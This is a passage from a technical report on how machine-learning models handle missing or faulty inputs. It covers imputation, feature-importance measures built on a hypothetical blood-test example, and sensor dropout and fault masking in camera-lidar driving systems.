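where $X_{\text{obs}}$ contains the recorded values and $M$ is the pattern of gaps. This is the conditional prediction with the pattern as extra evidence. When an explainer chooses the pattern, such evidence is a leak, as in the digits that L2X classified from one pixel. When the hospital's routine produces the pattern, a model that will work under the same routine should use it.

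Their main theorem shows that, for almost every smooth way of filling the gaps, a sufficiently flexible model approaches the best possible predictions as the training data grow, whatever the missingness mechanism. Suppose a record has two measurements, and a program enters 5 whenever the second is missing. All the incomplete records then lie on the line $x_2=5$. A complete record with continuous values has zero probability of lying exactly on that line, so the model can distinguish the incomplete records and treat them differently. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) had already proved a narrower version, which Le Morvan and colleagues describe as covering constant imputation of a single incomplete feature under MAR.

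The theorem assumes continuous measurements. If a program fills the gaps in a yes/no column with "no", the filled values look the same as real "no" answers, and the model needs an indicator to tell them apart. The theorem also doesn't cover how much data the model needs. In the example, the predicted risk may have to jump at exactly $x_2=5$ and return to its former level at 5.01, which is hard to learn from a few thousand patients.

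A more natural plan is to estimate each missing value as accurately as possible and then apply the best model for complete records, but this works reliably only if the model is linear. Suppose low and high potassium are both dangerous, so that the risk score is $x^2$, where $x$ is the difference from the normal level. If a patient's $x$ is missing and has mean 0 and variance 1, the average score is $E[x^2]=1$. But the best estimate of $x$ is 0, so the model returns 0, the lowest possible risk. This error depends on how curved the risk function is and how uncertain the missing value remains.

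Le Morvan and colleagues conclude that it is easier to learn the imputation and the prediction together. They learned both using NeuMiss, a network that captures how the missing values depend on the recorded ones for any pattern of gaps. In simulations with non-linear outcomes, this joint approach predicted better than the two-step methods they tried.

McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* that even perfect imputation can make predictions worse. Filling every gap with the true value hides which patients were tested, and so which ones had a doctor worried enough to order the test. If the doctor's worry predicts the outcome and appears nowhere else in the record, imputation removes useful evidence. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Le Morvan and colleagues, which relies on imputed values being recognisable.

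### A blood test that most patients never had

The same evidence can make an attribution method's results misleading. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, doctors order a blood test for the 200 they are worried about.

| Group | Patients | Patients who deteriorate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Tested, normal result | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Tested, abnormal result | 100 | 50 | 50% |

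A model trained on these records learns to output 2% when the result is missing. If an explainer hides a tested patient's abnormal result using the same code for "missing", the output falls from 50% to 2%, so the result gets a leave-one-out score of 48 percentage points. But the risk among all tested patients is 60/200, or 30%. The abnormal result raised the risk by only 20 points, and the other 28 points come from the doctor's decision to order the test.

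For a patient with a normal result, the score even has the wrong sign. The output falls from 10% to 2% when the explainer hides the result, so the normal result appears to raise the risk by 8 points. Compared with the 30% for tested patients, the normal result lowers the risk by 20 points.

The explanation accurately describes what this model would do without the result, but that behavior is also a problem in practice. If the laboratory's computer fails to deliver a result, the record looks as if nobody had ordered the test, and the model predicts a 2% risk for a patient from a group with a 30% risk.

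Masked training doesn't solve the problem if hidden results get the same code as tests that were never done. If training hides half of the tested patients' results, the best output for that code is 5.1%, which is wrong for both groups. The same problem arose when a zero could be either a measurement or a hidden value. The model needs separate codes for "not tested" and "tested, result unknown" so that it can learn to output 2% for the first and 30% for the second.

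With separate codes, the decision to test becomes a separate feature, and its share of the credit depends on the scoring rule. The risk after an abnormal result is 42.4 points above the overall risk of 7.6%. If the decision is counted first and the result second, the decision gets 22.4 of those points and the result gets 20. The Shapley value averages this order with the opposite one, in which the result gets all 42.4 points because it also reveals that the test took place. The decision therefore gets 11.2 points and the result 31.2.

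### Additive models with a term for each gap

McTavish and colleagues build separate codes for the reasons a value is missing into a model that a doctor can read. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves' values to get a risk score. Their version, M-GAM, also has indicator terms, which add a constant to the score when a value is missing, with a different constant for each known reason. Its adjustment terms change the curve of one feature when another is missing. In the blood-test example, "not ordered" and "sample lost" would each have their own constant, and a doctor could see both in the model.

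Imputation makes such models harder to interpret. If a program estimates a missing $x_3$ as $x_1+2x_2$, the curve for $x_3$ becomes a function of two other features, and no single curve shows the effect of $x_1$.

The adjustment terms also solve the problem of two duplicate features. Each copy can have a weight of 0.5, with an adjustment of 0.5 when the other copy is missing, so the output is right in both cases. With three copies, however, the adjustments are too simple. Each copy needs a weight of 1/3 when all three are present, and an adjustment of 1/6 when one of the others is missing. When two are missing, the remaining copy gets a weight of $1/3+1/6+1/6=2/3$ instead of 1.

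M-GAM is fitted with a fixed penalty for every non-zero coefficient, which keeps the number of terms small. McTavish and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed imputation when they added MAR gaps to real data sets, and did about as well as imputation when the data had only their natural gaps. The second result is more relevant to hospitals, where M-GAM's main advantage is that people can read it.

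### Importance with and without the gaps

A test's importance can also depend on how often doctors use it. *Feature Importance Metrics in the Presence of Missing Data* (von Kleist, Wendland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes importance under full data from importance under observed data. A biomedical researcher studying how troponin relates to heart attacks wants importance under full data, which measures how useful troponin would be if every patient had every measurement. Importance under observed data suits an engineer whose model will run in a hospital with unchanged testing habits.

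Both are leave-one-out measures for a whole population. With $L$ for the prediction error and $f_{-j}$ for a model that never receives feature $j$, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$E\bigl[L(Y,\,f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr]-E\bigl[L(Y,\,f(X))\bigr].$$

For full-data importance, $X$ contains the true value of every feature. For observed-data importance, $X$ is the record with its missing values, and leaving out a feature also leaves out whether its value is missing.

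Observed-data importance therefore includes the decision to test. In the blood-test example, the test's importance is 0.089 with cross-entropy as the error measure. Knowing only whether a patient had the test accounts for 0.068 of this, or 77%. The table isn't enough to calculate the full-data importance, because nobody knows what the 800 untested patients' results would have been.

The doctoral thesis that includes the paper, *Deciding What to Measure* (von Kleist, 2025), gives the details of its simulations. In one, three features, each more predictive than the last, were present 75, 50 and 30% of the time. Full-data importance rose from the first feature to the third, but observed-data importance stayed about level because the more predictive features were missing more often. In another, the third feature's value influenced whether the other two were present later. Its observed-data importance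 fell because the missing values in the other two now carried some of its information.

Estimating full-data importance requires strong assumptions. One method uses only complete records and gives more weight to those that were unlikely to be complete. If one kind of patient has a complete record half the time and another kind a tenth of the time, their records get weights of 2 and 10. The method fails for patients who never have complete records. Its estimates were also badly biased in a simulation with three features that were present 40, 20 and 10% of the time. If the gaps were independent, all three would be present together at only 0.8% of time points.

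Multiple imputation can also estimate full-data importance, but only if the imputation uses the outcome. Leaving it out means assuming that the missing values would add nothing to the prediction, when the analyst wants to find out whether they would. For observed-data importance, filling gaps with the average is acceptable if the model also receives the indicators. Filling gaps with the best estimate from the other features biases both measures, because it copies information from those features into the column under study.

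Few analysts say which kind of importance they report. Von Kleist and his co-authors list a dozen clinical prediction studies that don't state their assumptions about missing values. *AICO* (2025), which presents a significance test for features, has since adopted the distinction between kinds of importance and suggests that observed-data importance may be more relevant when values will still be missing after deployment.

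### Which test to use more often

Neither measure shows which tests a hospital should perform more often. According to a review that von Kleist cites, covering 63 studies in 15 countries, doctors underused 17 of 47 diagnostic tests in more than half of cases and overused 11 of them more than half the time. He and his co-authors therefore propose the feature measurement importance gradient (FMIG), which estimates how much prediction improves if the odds of performing a test rise slightly for every patient. Rearranged, their formula is

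$$G_j=E\bigl[\pi_j(1-\pi_j)\,(L_0-L_1)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the probability that a patient gets test $j$, given the record so far. Among patients with the same record so far, $L_0$ is the average error for those who don't get the test, and $L_1$ for those who do.

In a simulation, FMIG was zero for a feature that was always present and positive for one that was present half the time. A third feature never changed and was always present at the first time point. Its FMIG was slightly negative because repeated measurements added no information. This feature had high importance under both full and observed data, so those two measures would have been a poor guide to whether to collect more of it.

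The factor $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$ means that FMIG, unlike full-data importance, doesn't require every patient to have some chance of a complete record. It also makes FMIG zero for a test that nobody gets, however useful. A test that half the patients get has a factor of 0.25, while one that 2% get has a factor of about 0.02, so the rarer test would need to reduce the error about 13 times as much to rank equally. A hospital with money for 100 more tests should therefore compare each test's $L_0-L_1$ and cost, rather than $G_j$.

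FMIG also assumes that the decision to test depends only on what is already in the record. The blood-test example violates this assumption if the doctors' worries are not on record. Almost all untested patients stay well, so their outcomes are easy to predict, and their average cross-entropy is 0.098, compared with 0.509 for tested patients. FMIG is then $0.2\times0.8\times(0.098-0.509)\approx-0.07$, as if more testing would make the predictions worse.

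### How imputation changes Shapley values

An attribution method run on completed records treats imputed values as real ones. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear model with one feature, whose Shapley value is the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Filling a gap with the average therefore makes the Shapley value zero. This is reasonable if the gap carries no information. In the blood-test example it would be wrong, because not having the test lowers the risk from 7.6% to 2%.

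The average size of the feature's scores falls as more patients in the test data lack the value. Vo and colleagues say that gaps in the training data can increase it, because filling them with the average reduces the feature's variance, which is in the denominator of the slope. But if the values are missing completely at random, the covariance in the numerator shrinks by the same factor on average, so the slope doesn't change systematically. With several correlated features the slopes do change, because filling such gaps with averages is the same operation as masked training with mean replacement.

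They also deleted values completely at random from four data sets and compared the Shapley values with those of a linear regression on the complete data. The table shows some of their results for California house prices. Both errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better. MissForest estimates the missing values with random forests, and DIMV estimates them from the recorded values, assuming a normal distribution.

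| Method | Prediction error, 20% missing | Shapley error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | Shapley error, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no imputation | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |
| Column average | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |
| MICE | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.263 | 0.090 |
| MissForest | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| DIMV | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |

MissForest predicted best with 20% of the values missing and XGBoost with 80%, but DIMV had the lowest Shapley error in both cases. Vo and colleagues conclude that using XGBoost directly on incomplete data can seriously affect explanations. Their table doesn't support this well, because XGBoost's Shapley error is about the same with 20% missing as with 80%. Much of that error probably comes from the difference between a tree model and the linear regression used as the reference. The prediction errors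 are also odd, since filling gaps with the average gives a slightly lower error with 80% missing than with 20%.

Other studies confirm that missing values affect importance scores, though by varying amounts. In *Imputation for prediction* (2024), shuffling an important feature's values among patients hurt predictions about half as much, on average, where the values were imputed as where they were observed, and only a tenth as much for many features. *Preservation of Feature Stability in Machine Learning Under Data Uncertainty* (2024) describes a random forest whose importance scores changed noticeably as soon as values went missing.

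The feature ranking was more stable in *ITU-DESC* (2026), a clinical model that predicts dementia from 38 features of participants in UK Biobank, a large research cohort. The main analysis filled each gap with a random draw that didn't depend on the participant, to remove any information in the pattern of gaps. When the researchers refitted the model with the tree software's own handling of missing values, the same six features ranked highest, including age and a genetic risk score for Alzheimer's disease. Most changes were shifts of a few places in the middle of the ranking. This check is useful for any clinical model, but the result may not apply to hospital records, where doctors choose the tests and the gaps probably contain more information.

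### Whether the missing result would change the prediction

A doctor with an incomplete record can act now or order the missing test first. In *Missing Value Uncertainty*, Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues argue that a model's ordinary confidence, the probability that the predicted class is correct, is a poor guide to this choice. They call this soft confidence and add a second measure, hard confidence, which is the probability that the predicted class would stay the same if all the missing values became known.

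Suppose a model gives two patients a 60% risk of deteriorating each. For the first, the missing test has an 80% chance of raising the risk to 70% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 20%. For the second, any result would leave the risk between 55% and 65%. The soft confidence is 60% for both. If the model predicts deterioration whenever the risk is above 50%, the hard confidence is 80% for the first patient and 100% for the second, because no test result would change the second patient's prediction.

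One way to estimate hard confidence is to generate many plausible values for the gaps and count how often the predicted class changes, but this is slow for images. Burnett and colleagues train a second network to output the whole distribution of predictions. They first train an ordinary classifier on complete inputs, then hide parts of those inputs and train the second network to predict the classifier's output on the complete versions. They check calibration by testing whether predictions with a hard confidence of 80% stay the same 80% of the time. On photographs of faces with the top or bottom half hidden, the second network was about as well calibrated as the slow method and at least 100 times faster.

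The tests of the method used synthetic data and images, not patients. The method also needs complete training data, which hospitals rarely have. A hospital could train it on the 200 patients with blood-test results, but the 800 others are healthier, so the method would probably overestimate how often the untested patients' results would be abnormal. It is better suited to values missing because a device failed at random than to values missing because a doctor chose not to order a test. The 50% cutoff is another limitation, since a hospital may want an alarm at a much lower risk. If the alarm is set at 20%, a patient whose result is pending triggers it, because their risk is 30%. Half of these patients will have a normal result, which lowers their risk to 10% and cancels the alarm, so the hard confidence is only 50%.

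### When testing habits change

A model that uses missing values as evidence depends on doctors' testing habits staying the same. Suppose the hospital in the blood-test example starts to test everyone, and all 800 previously untested patients have normal results. The patients are no sicker than before, so 76 of the 1,000 still deteriorate. But the model learned that a normal result means a 10% risk, because doctors used to test only the patients they were worried about. It now predicts 140 cases, 90 among the 900 patients with normal results and 50 among the other 100. If the hospital runs out of test kits instead, the model outputs 2% for everyone and predicts 20 cases.

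The optimality theorem assumes that values go missing in the same way in training and in use, so it gives no guarantee when the mechanism changes between the two. Burnett and colleagues note that most work on missing values makes the same assumption. They cite Zhou and colleagues (2023) and Stokes and colleagues (2025) as exceptions that study such changes, called "missingness shifts".

*ITU-DESC* fills missing values with random draws, which discards the information about who was tested. This makes a model less dependent on testing habits, but it can also distort the risks the model learns. If a program randomly assigns an abnormal result to half of the 800 untested patients, the abnormal group grows to 500 patients, of whom about 58 deteriorate. The model then learns a risk of 11.6% for an abnormal result, although half of the patients with a real abnormal result deteriorated.

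Separate codes for different kinds of missing value help when a result is lost, but not when doctors change which patients they test. A hospital can detect some of these changes early by tracking how often each value is missing. If doctors test the same number of patients but choose different ones, that rate stays the same, and the hospital may notice the problem only when the predictions stop matching the outcomes.

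## Multi-sensor systems with failed or faulty sensors

A sensor can fail by sending no data or by sending wrong readings. When no data arrive, the system can usually detect this and pass the model a mask. But an anomalous reading arrives on time and in the right format, so the mask marks it as present and the model treats it as evidence. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) points out that the features a network computes from such a reading still have the expected shape, so nothing stops them from reaching the later layers.

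A fault detector can turn a wrong value into a missing feature. If it flags a reading as anomalous, the system can discard the reading and mark the sensor as missing, much as certified patch defences hide image regions that may contain a sticker. The quality of the prediction then depends on how robust the model is to missing features.

Self-driving cars are the best-studied case. Many of them combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Most of the experiments below use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The network has to mark cars, pedestrians and other objects with three-dimensional boxes. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which is high if the network finds most objects with few false detections. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also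 counts errors in properties such as size, orientation and speed. This report gives both on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Training with whole sensors missing

Sensor dropout is masked training that removes whole sensors. *Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a network called CMT this way, giving it only the cameras or only the lidar in some training steps. The table shows its mAP. The last column is for networks of the same design trained on only the listed sensors.

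| Sensors in the test | Ordinary training | Sensor dropout | Trained on these sensors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 69.1 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Lidar only | 48.7 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| Cameras only | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.6 |

After ordinary training, the network detected no objects without the lidar, although the cameras still showed every object in view. After training with sensor dropout, it scored within 2.3 points of a network specialised for camera images and within 0.7 points of one specialised for lidar. Few of the earlier experiments included this comparison, which is close to a direct test of missing-feature robustness. The specialised network approximates the best prediction that the remaining sensor allows. Sensor dropout also did not lower the network's score when both sensors worked.

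Other networks show the same divide. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, compared how networks performed with the lidar switched off. Four networks trained with dropped sensors, including CMT and *UniBEV* (2023), had a mean average precision (mAP) between 35.0 and 42.5. Six others scored at most 0.2, although they were about as accurate as the first four when both sensors worked.

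Sensor dropout also helps outside driving. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tests an event detector with eight sensors and reports AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a real event above a non-event. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With no sensors missing, AUC was 1.000 with or without sensor dropout. With four missing, sensor dropout raised AUC from 0.741 to 0.982. With seven missing, it raised AUC only from 0.543 to 0.586, perhaps because a single sensor carried too little information.

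The effect of losing a sensor depends on how much of its information the other sensors can replace. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that, after training with sensor dropout, its network kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar. Because mAP is an average over all objects, these figures can't show that the network preserves "essential safety margins", as the paper claims. A one-third drop in mAP could come mostly from missing distant parked cars or from missing pedestrians close to the road.

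Sensors can also fail intermittently. According to *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025), most work on labelling every pixel of a scene covers sensors that are entirely missing or noisy, but often omits those that drop out at random. *ModalPatch* (2026) tests random dropouts in driving by discarding camera and lidar data independently, each with a probability of 10, 30 or 50%. At 50%, both are missing a quarter of the time, and a network can then predict only from earlier observations. For most networks tested, the researchers replaced missing data with zeros, which a network may process as if they were measurements.

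### When a faulty lidar is worse than none

Training a network for absent inputs does not by itself protect it against wrong ones. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions. It modified BEVFusion, an existing network that converts camera and lidar data into overhead maps of the scene and joins them. The modified network averages the two maps instead, and its later layers were trained on an equal mixture of inputs from both sensors, from the lidar alone and from the cameras alone. The paper also tested five kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity: fewer lidar beams, fog in the camera images, motion blur, and sensors misaligned in space or in time.

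| Condition | NDS, BEVFusion | NDS, SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 70.3 | 69.7 |
| Lidar only | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| Cameras only | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Corrupted data, average of 15 tests | 52.7 | 53.2 |

The new version gained 16 points without cameras and almost 14 without lidar, but only half a point on corrupted data. Essl and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the maps, and the best of these gained 1.1 points. With both sensors working, NDS fell by 0.6 points and mAP rose by 0.5. The experiment changed the fusion rule as well as the training, so the gains can't be attributed to sensor dropout alone. It also doesn't show how much improvement was possible on the corrupted data, since fog and blur destroy some of the information.

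MoME, the network of Park and colleagues, is a more extreme example. It has three decoders, one each for camera data, lidar data and the combination, and a router that chooses one of them for each candidate object. When Thai and colleagues reran MoME, its mAP was 71.2 with both sensors working, 42.4 with the lidar switched off, and 10.8 under crosstalk, which is interference between lidar sensors that adds false points to the point cloud. Switching the lidar off under crosstalk would therefore have roughly quadrupled the score.

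The router's training may explain this. Park and colleagues switched off the lidar in a third of the training examples and the cameras in another third, and trained the router to choose the decoder for the sensors that were still on. When the lidar was off, the router sent 92% of candidate objects to the camera decoder. But it sent 99% to the combined decoder in fog and 95% in snow, about the same as in normal conditions. Learning to detect a missing sensor doesn't necessarily teach a router to detect false lidar points. The combined decoder may still have been the right choice in fog and snow, since mAP stayed at 67.9 and 63.5.

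Crosstalk was also an exception. In 19 of the 21 kinds of corruption that Thai and colleagues tested on MoME, mAP stayed above 42.4, the score with the lidar switched off, so switching it off would have made detection worse. With random noise in the lidar points, for example, the network still scored about 70. Several other networks have published scores of around 68 under crosstalk, so the weakness may be specific to MoME, although those tests used different levels of severity. A system should therefore mask a sensor only when its readings are worse than no readings, not whenever they look unusual.

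Thai and colleagues propose repairing corrupted readings instead of discarding them. They leave the original network unchanged and train small modules to correct the features computed from each sensor. On KITTI-C, another driving benchmark, the modules raised the average precision for cars from 73.7 to 77.0 across 20 kinds of corruption, and from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow. Under crosstalk, they raised MoME's mAP only from 10.8 to 16.3, far below the score without any lidar. Repair works if the reading still contains usable information, but the modules lowered MoME's score by half a point when both sensors worked.

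In one benchmark, sensor dropout seems to help against corruption. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six networks on 16 kinds of sensor problem in *MSC-Bench*. CMT, which was trained with sensor dropout, kept 67% of its normal NDS on average, while the other five kept between 55 and 62%. However, eight of the problems only remove data, such as camera images or lidar beams, so they resemble the conditions CMT trained for. CMT also received larger images than the others. Outside driving, *Modality Invariant Multimodal Learning to Handle Missing Modalities* (2024) reports that adding extreme noise to the inputs noticeably reduced the accuracy of a network designed for missing inputs.

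### Whether to mask a suspect sensor

A system often has to act on a fault alarm before anyone can confirm it. *VALISENS* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for dirt, ice, fogging and defects in raw camera images and can report them to the part of the system that combines the sensors. In its tests, worsening camera conditions reduced an object detector's mAP from 65 to 54 and then to 28. Masking the camera would help only if the system performed better with the remaining sensors alone than with the degraded camera included.

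An invented example shows how much depends on the masked model. Suppose a model is 95% accurate when all sensors work and 40% accurate with an undetected fault, and that faults occur 2% of the time. Without a fault detector, its overall accuracy is

$$0.98\times0.95+0.02\times0.40=93.9\%.$$

Suppose the system also has a detector that catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm for 1% of normal readings. The system masks the sensor after every alarm.

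| Situation | Share of the time | Accuracy if masking works well | Accuracy if masking works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor works, no alarm | 97.02% | 95% | 95% |
| Sensor works, false alarm | 0.98% | 90% | 50% |
| Fault caught | 1.80% | 90% | 50% |
| Fault missed | 0.20% | 40% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 94.8% | 93.6% |

If the model is 90% accurate with the sensor masked, the detector raises overall accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%. If the model is only 50% accurate with the sensor masked, overall accuracy falls to 93.6%, even though 50% is better than the 40% with an undetected fault. False alarms cause the loss, because each one lowers accuracy from 95% to 50%, while each caught fault raises it only from 40% to 50%.

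In general, let $\pi$ be the share of the time that the sensor is faulty, $d$ the share of faults the detector catches and $\alpha$ the rate of false alarms among normal readings. Masking helps if

$$\pi d\,(a_{\text{masked}}-a_{\text{fault}})>(1-\pi)\,\alpha\,(a_{\text{normal}}-a_{\text{masked}}),$$

where each $a$ is the accuracy in that condition. With the numbers above, the masked model has to be at least 59.4% accurate. If faults occur only 0.2% of the time, false alarms outnumber caught faults by more than five to one, and the threshold rises to 86.6%. The rarer the faults, the more robust the model has to be before masking pays off.

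By the same calculation, if sensor dropout makes the masked model 90% accurate but lowers accuracy on normal readings by 0.9 points, overall accuracy falls back to about 93.9% and the gain disappears. The small performance losses in the driving experiments therefore matter, because a car's sensors work most of the time.

The formula treats false alarms as random, but a detector may raise them mostly in unusual conditions. In heavy fog, for example, it may flag the lidar when the cameras are least able to replace it. Which values are missing then depends on the situation, as it does with medical tests that doctors order for a reason. Accuracy measured with randomly masked sensors would therefore be too optimistic.

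A system can also reduce a suspect sensor's weight instead of rejecting its readings. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses reliability scores to determine how much each sensor contributes. A false alarm then does less harm, but a sensor that really is faulty still has some influence on the result. Sensor dropout can also prepare a system to reject readings altogether. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) builds on it to filter out anomalous inputs, and reports similar or slightly better final scores in six simulated tasks.

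### A drone with a blacked-out camera

In *M3F-UAV*, Gao, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared keeping a failed sensor with removing it. Their network combines camera images, depth maps, lidar and measurements of the radio channel between a drone and a base station. One of its tasks is to choose the best radio beam for communicating with the drone. They pretrained the network with sensors dropped at random, then simulated failures by blacking out the camera image or the depth map, or by adding strong noise to the lidar or radio data. A separate classifier flagged failed sensors so the system could remove them.

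| Failed sensor | Accuracy with the failed data kept | Accuracy with the sensor removed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 53.6% | 81.9% |
| Depth | 52.0% | 84.7% |
| Lidar | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| Radio channel | 39.7% | 78.3% |

The network's accuracy was 89.2% with all sensors working. It still performed fairly well when any one sensor was missing, but training it with missing sensors did not protect it against noisy radio data, which reduced accuracy to less than half. When the system removed that data, accuracy recovered to 78.3%.

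The camera result is a clear case of missingness bias. A completely black image contains no more information about the drone than no image, but accuracy was 28 points lower when the network processed the black image. The network had trained with the camera's features left out, not with a black image in their place.

The right-hand column is probably too optimistic for real use. Its figures for the camera, depth and lidar are identical to those for networks fine-tuned without that sensor, although the researchers say the failure test used a network fine-tuned on normal data. Either way, the figures don't account for missed faults. The data are also simulated, only one sensor fails at a time, and the failures are severe enough to recognise easily. The experiment shows that masking can work well when detection is almost perfect, but a sensor that drifts slowly would be a harder test.

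### Finding the sensor behind an alarm

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the faulty sensor. Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, used integrated gradients to do this. He trained a network $F$ to output a value near 1 for normal readings and near 0 for anomalous ones. To explain an alarm about a set of readings $x$, the method finds the closest point $u^*$ in a collection of normal readings, uses it as the replacement value, and takes 2,000 steps between the two. By completeness, the scores sum to $F(u^*)-F(x)$, which is close to 1 for an anomaly and close to 0 for a normal reading. Each sensor's score is its contribution to this total. In a synthetic example, three sensors accounted for most of it. The point $u^*$ also suggests what the readings should have been.

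A normal reading is a suitable replacement value here, as with the generated "normal" patients, because the engineer wants to know what makes the readings abnormal. A sensor whose reading equals the replacement value receives no attribution, which was a problem for the black parts of a whale but is desirable here.

The method can have difficulty when sensors duplicate each other. Suppose two thermometers in the same air duct normally agree, but one is stuck at 15 degrees while the other correctly reads 25. The closest normal point is 20 degrees for both, so each is 5 degrees off. If the alarm score is the sum of squared differences from the average reading, each thermometer gets half the blame. With a third thermometer that also reads 25, the closest normal point is 21.7 degrees for all three. The stuck thermometer gets two thirds of the blame and the others get a sixth each. But if two of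 the three are stuck at 15 degrees, the working thermometer gets two thirds of the blame.

Evidence from real equipment is limited. Sipple also used data from climate-control devices, but the labelled anomalies covered only one type of failure. Sipple and Youssef (2022) later introduced a measure called attribution error in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*. They report that their method, which also uses integrated gradients, had significantly lower errors than the alternatives on labelled real-world data.

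These methods explain the alarm, not the prediction of the model that uses the sensors. The distinction matters because a good model may compensate for a lost sensor. Yan and colleagues found that switching off the lidar lowered mAP by 69.1 points after ordinary training but by 32.0 after training with sensor dropout. Switching off the cameras lowered it by 20.4 and 8.6 points, respectively. A low leave-one-out score therefore doesn't show that a sensor is useless, just as it didn't for the duplicate features, nor does it show that the sensor works.

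Measures of how much a model depends on a sensor can also mislead by failing to show that the model was trained to work without it. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) tracks how much a robot's control network depends on vision, language and the robot's own state during training. The share for vision was 0.37 before dropout, 0.19 during it and 0.37 again afterwards, so this measure alone would not distinguish the final network from the one before dropout.

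Leave-one-out scores are also unreliable for finding a faulty sensor. In MoME under crosstalk, masking the lidar would change the detections drastically, which would point to the fault. But if a network has learned to give a faulty lidar almost no weight, masking it changes almost nothing, so its score is near zero. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly argues that methods that combine sensors robustly hide the effects of a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault. The car may keep driving well on its cameras, and nobody may learn that the lidar needs repair until the cameras fail too.
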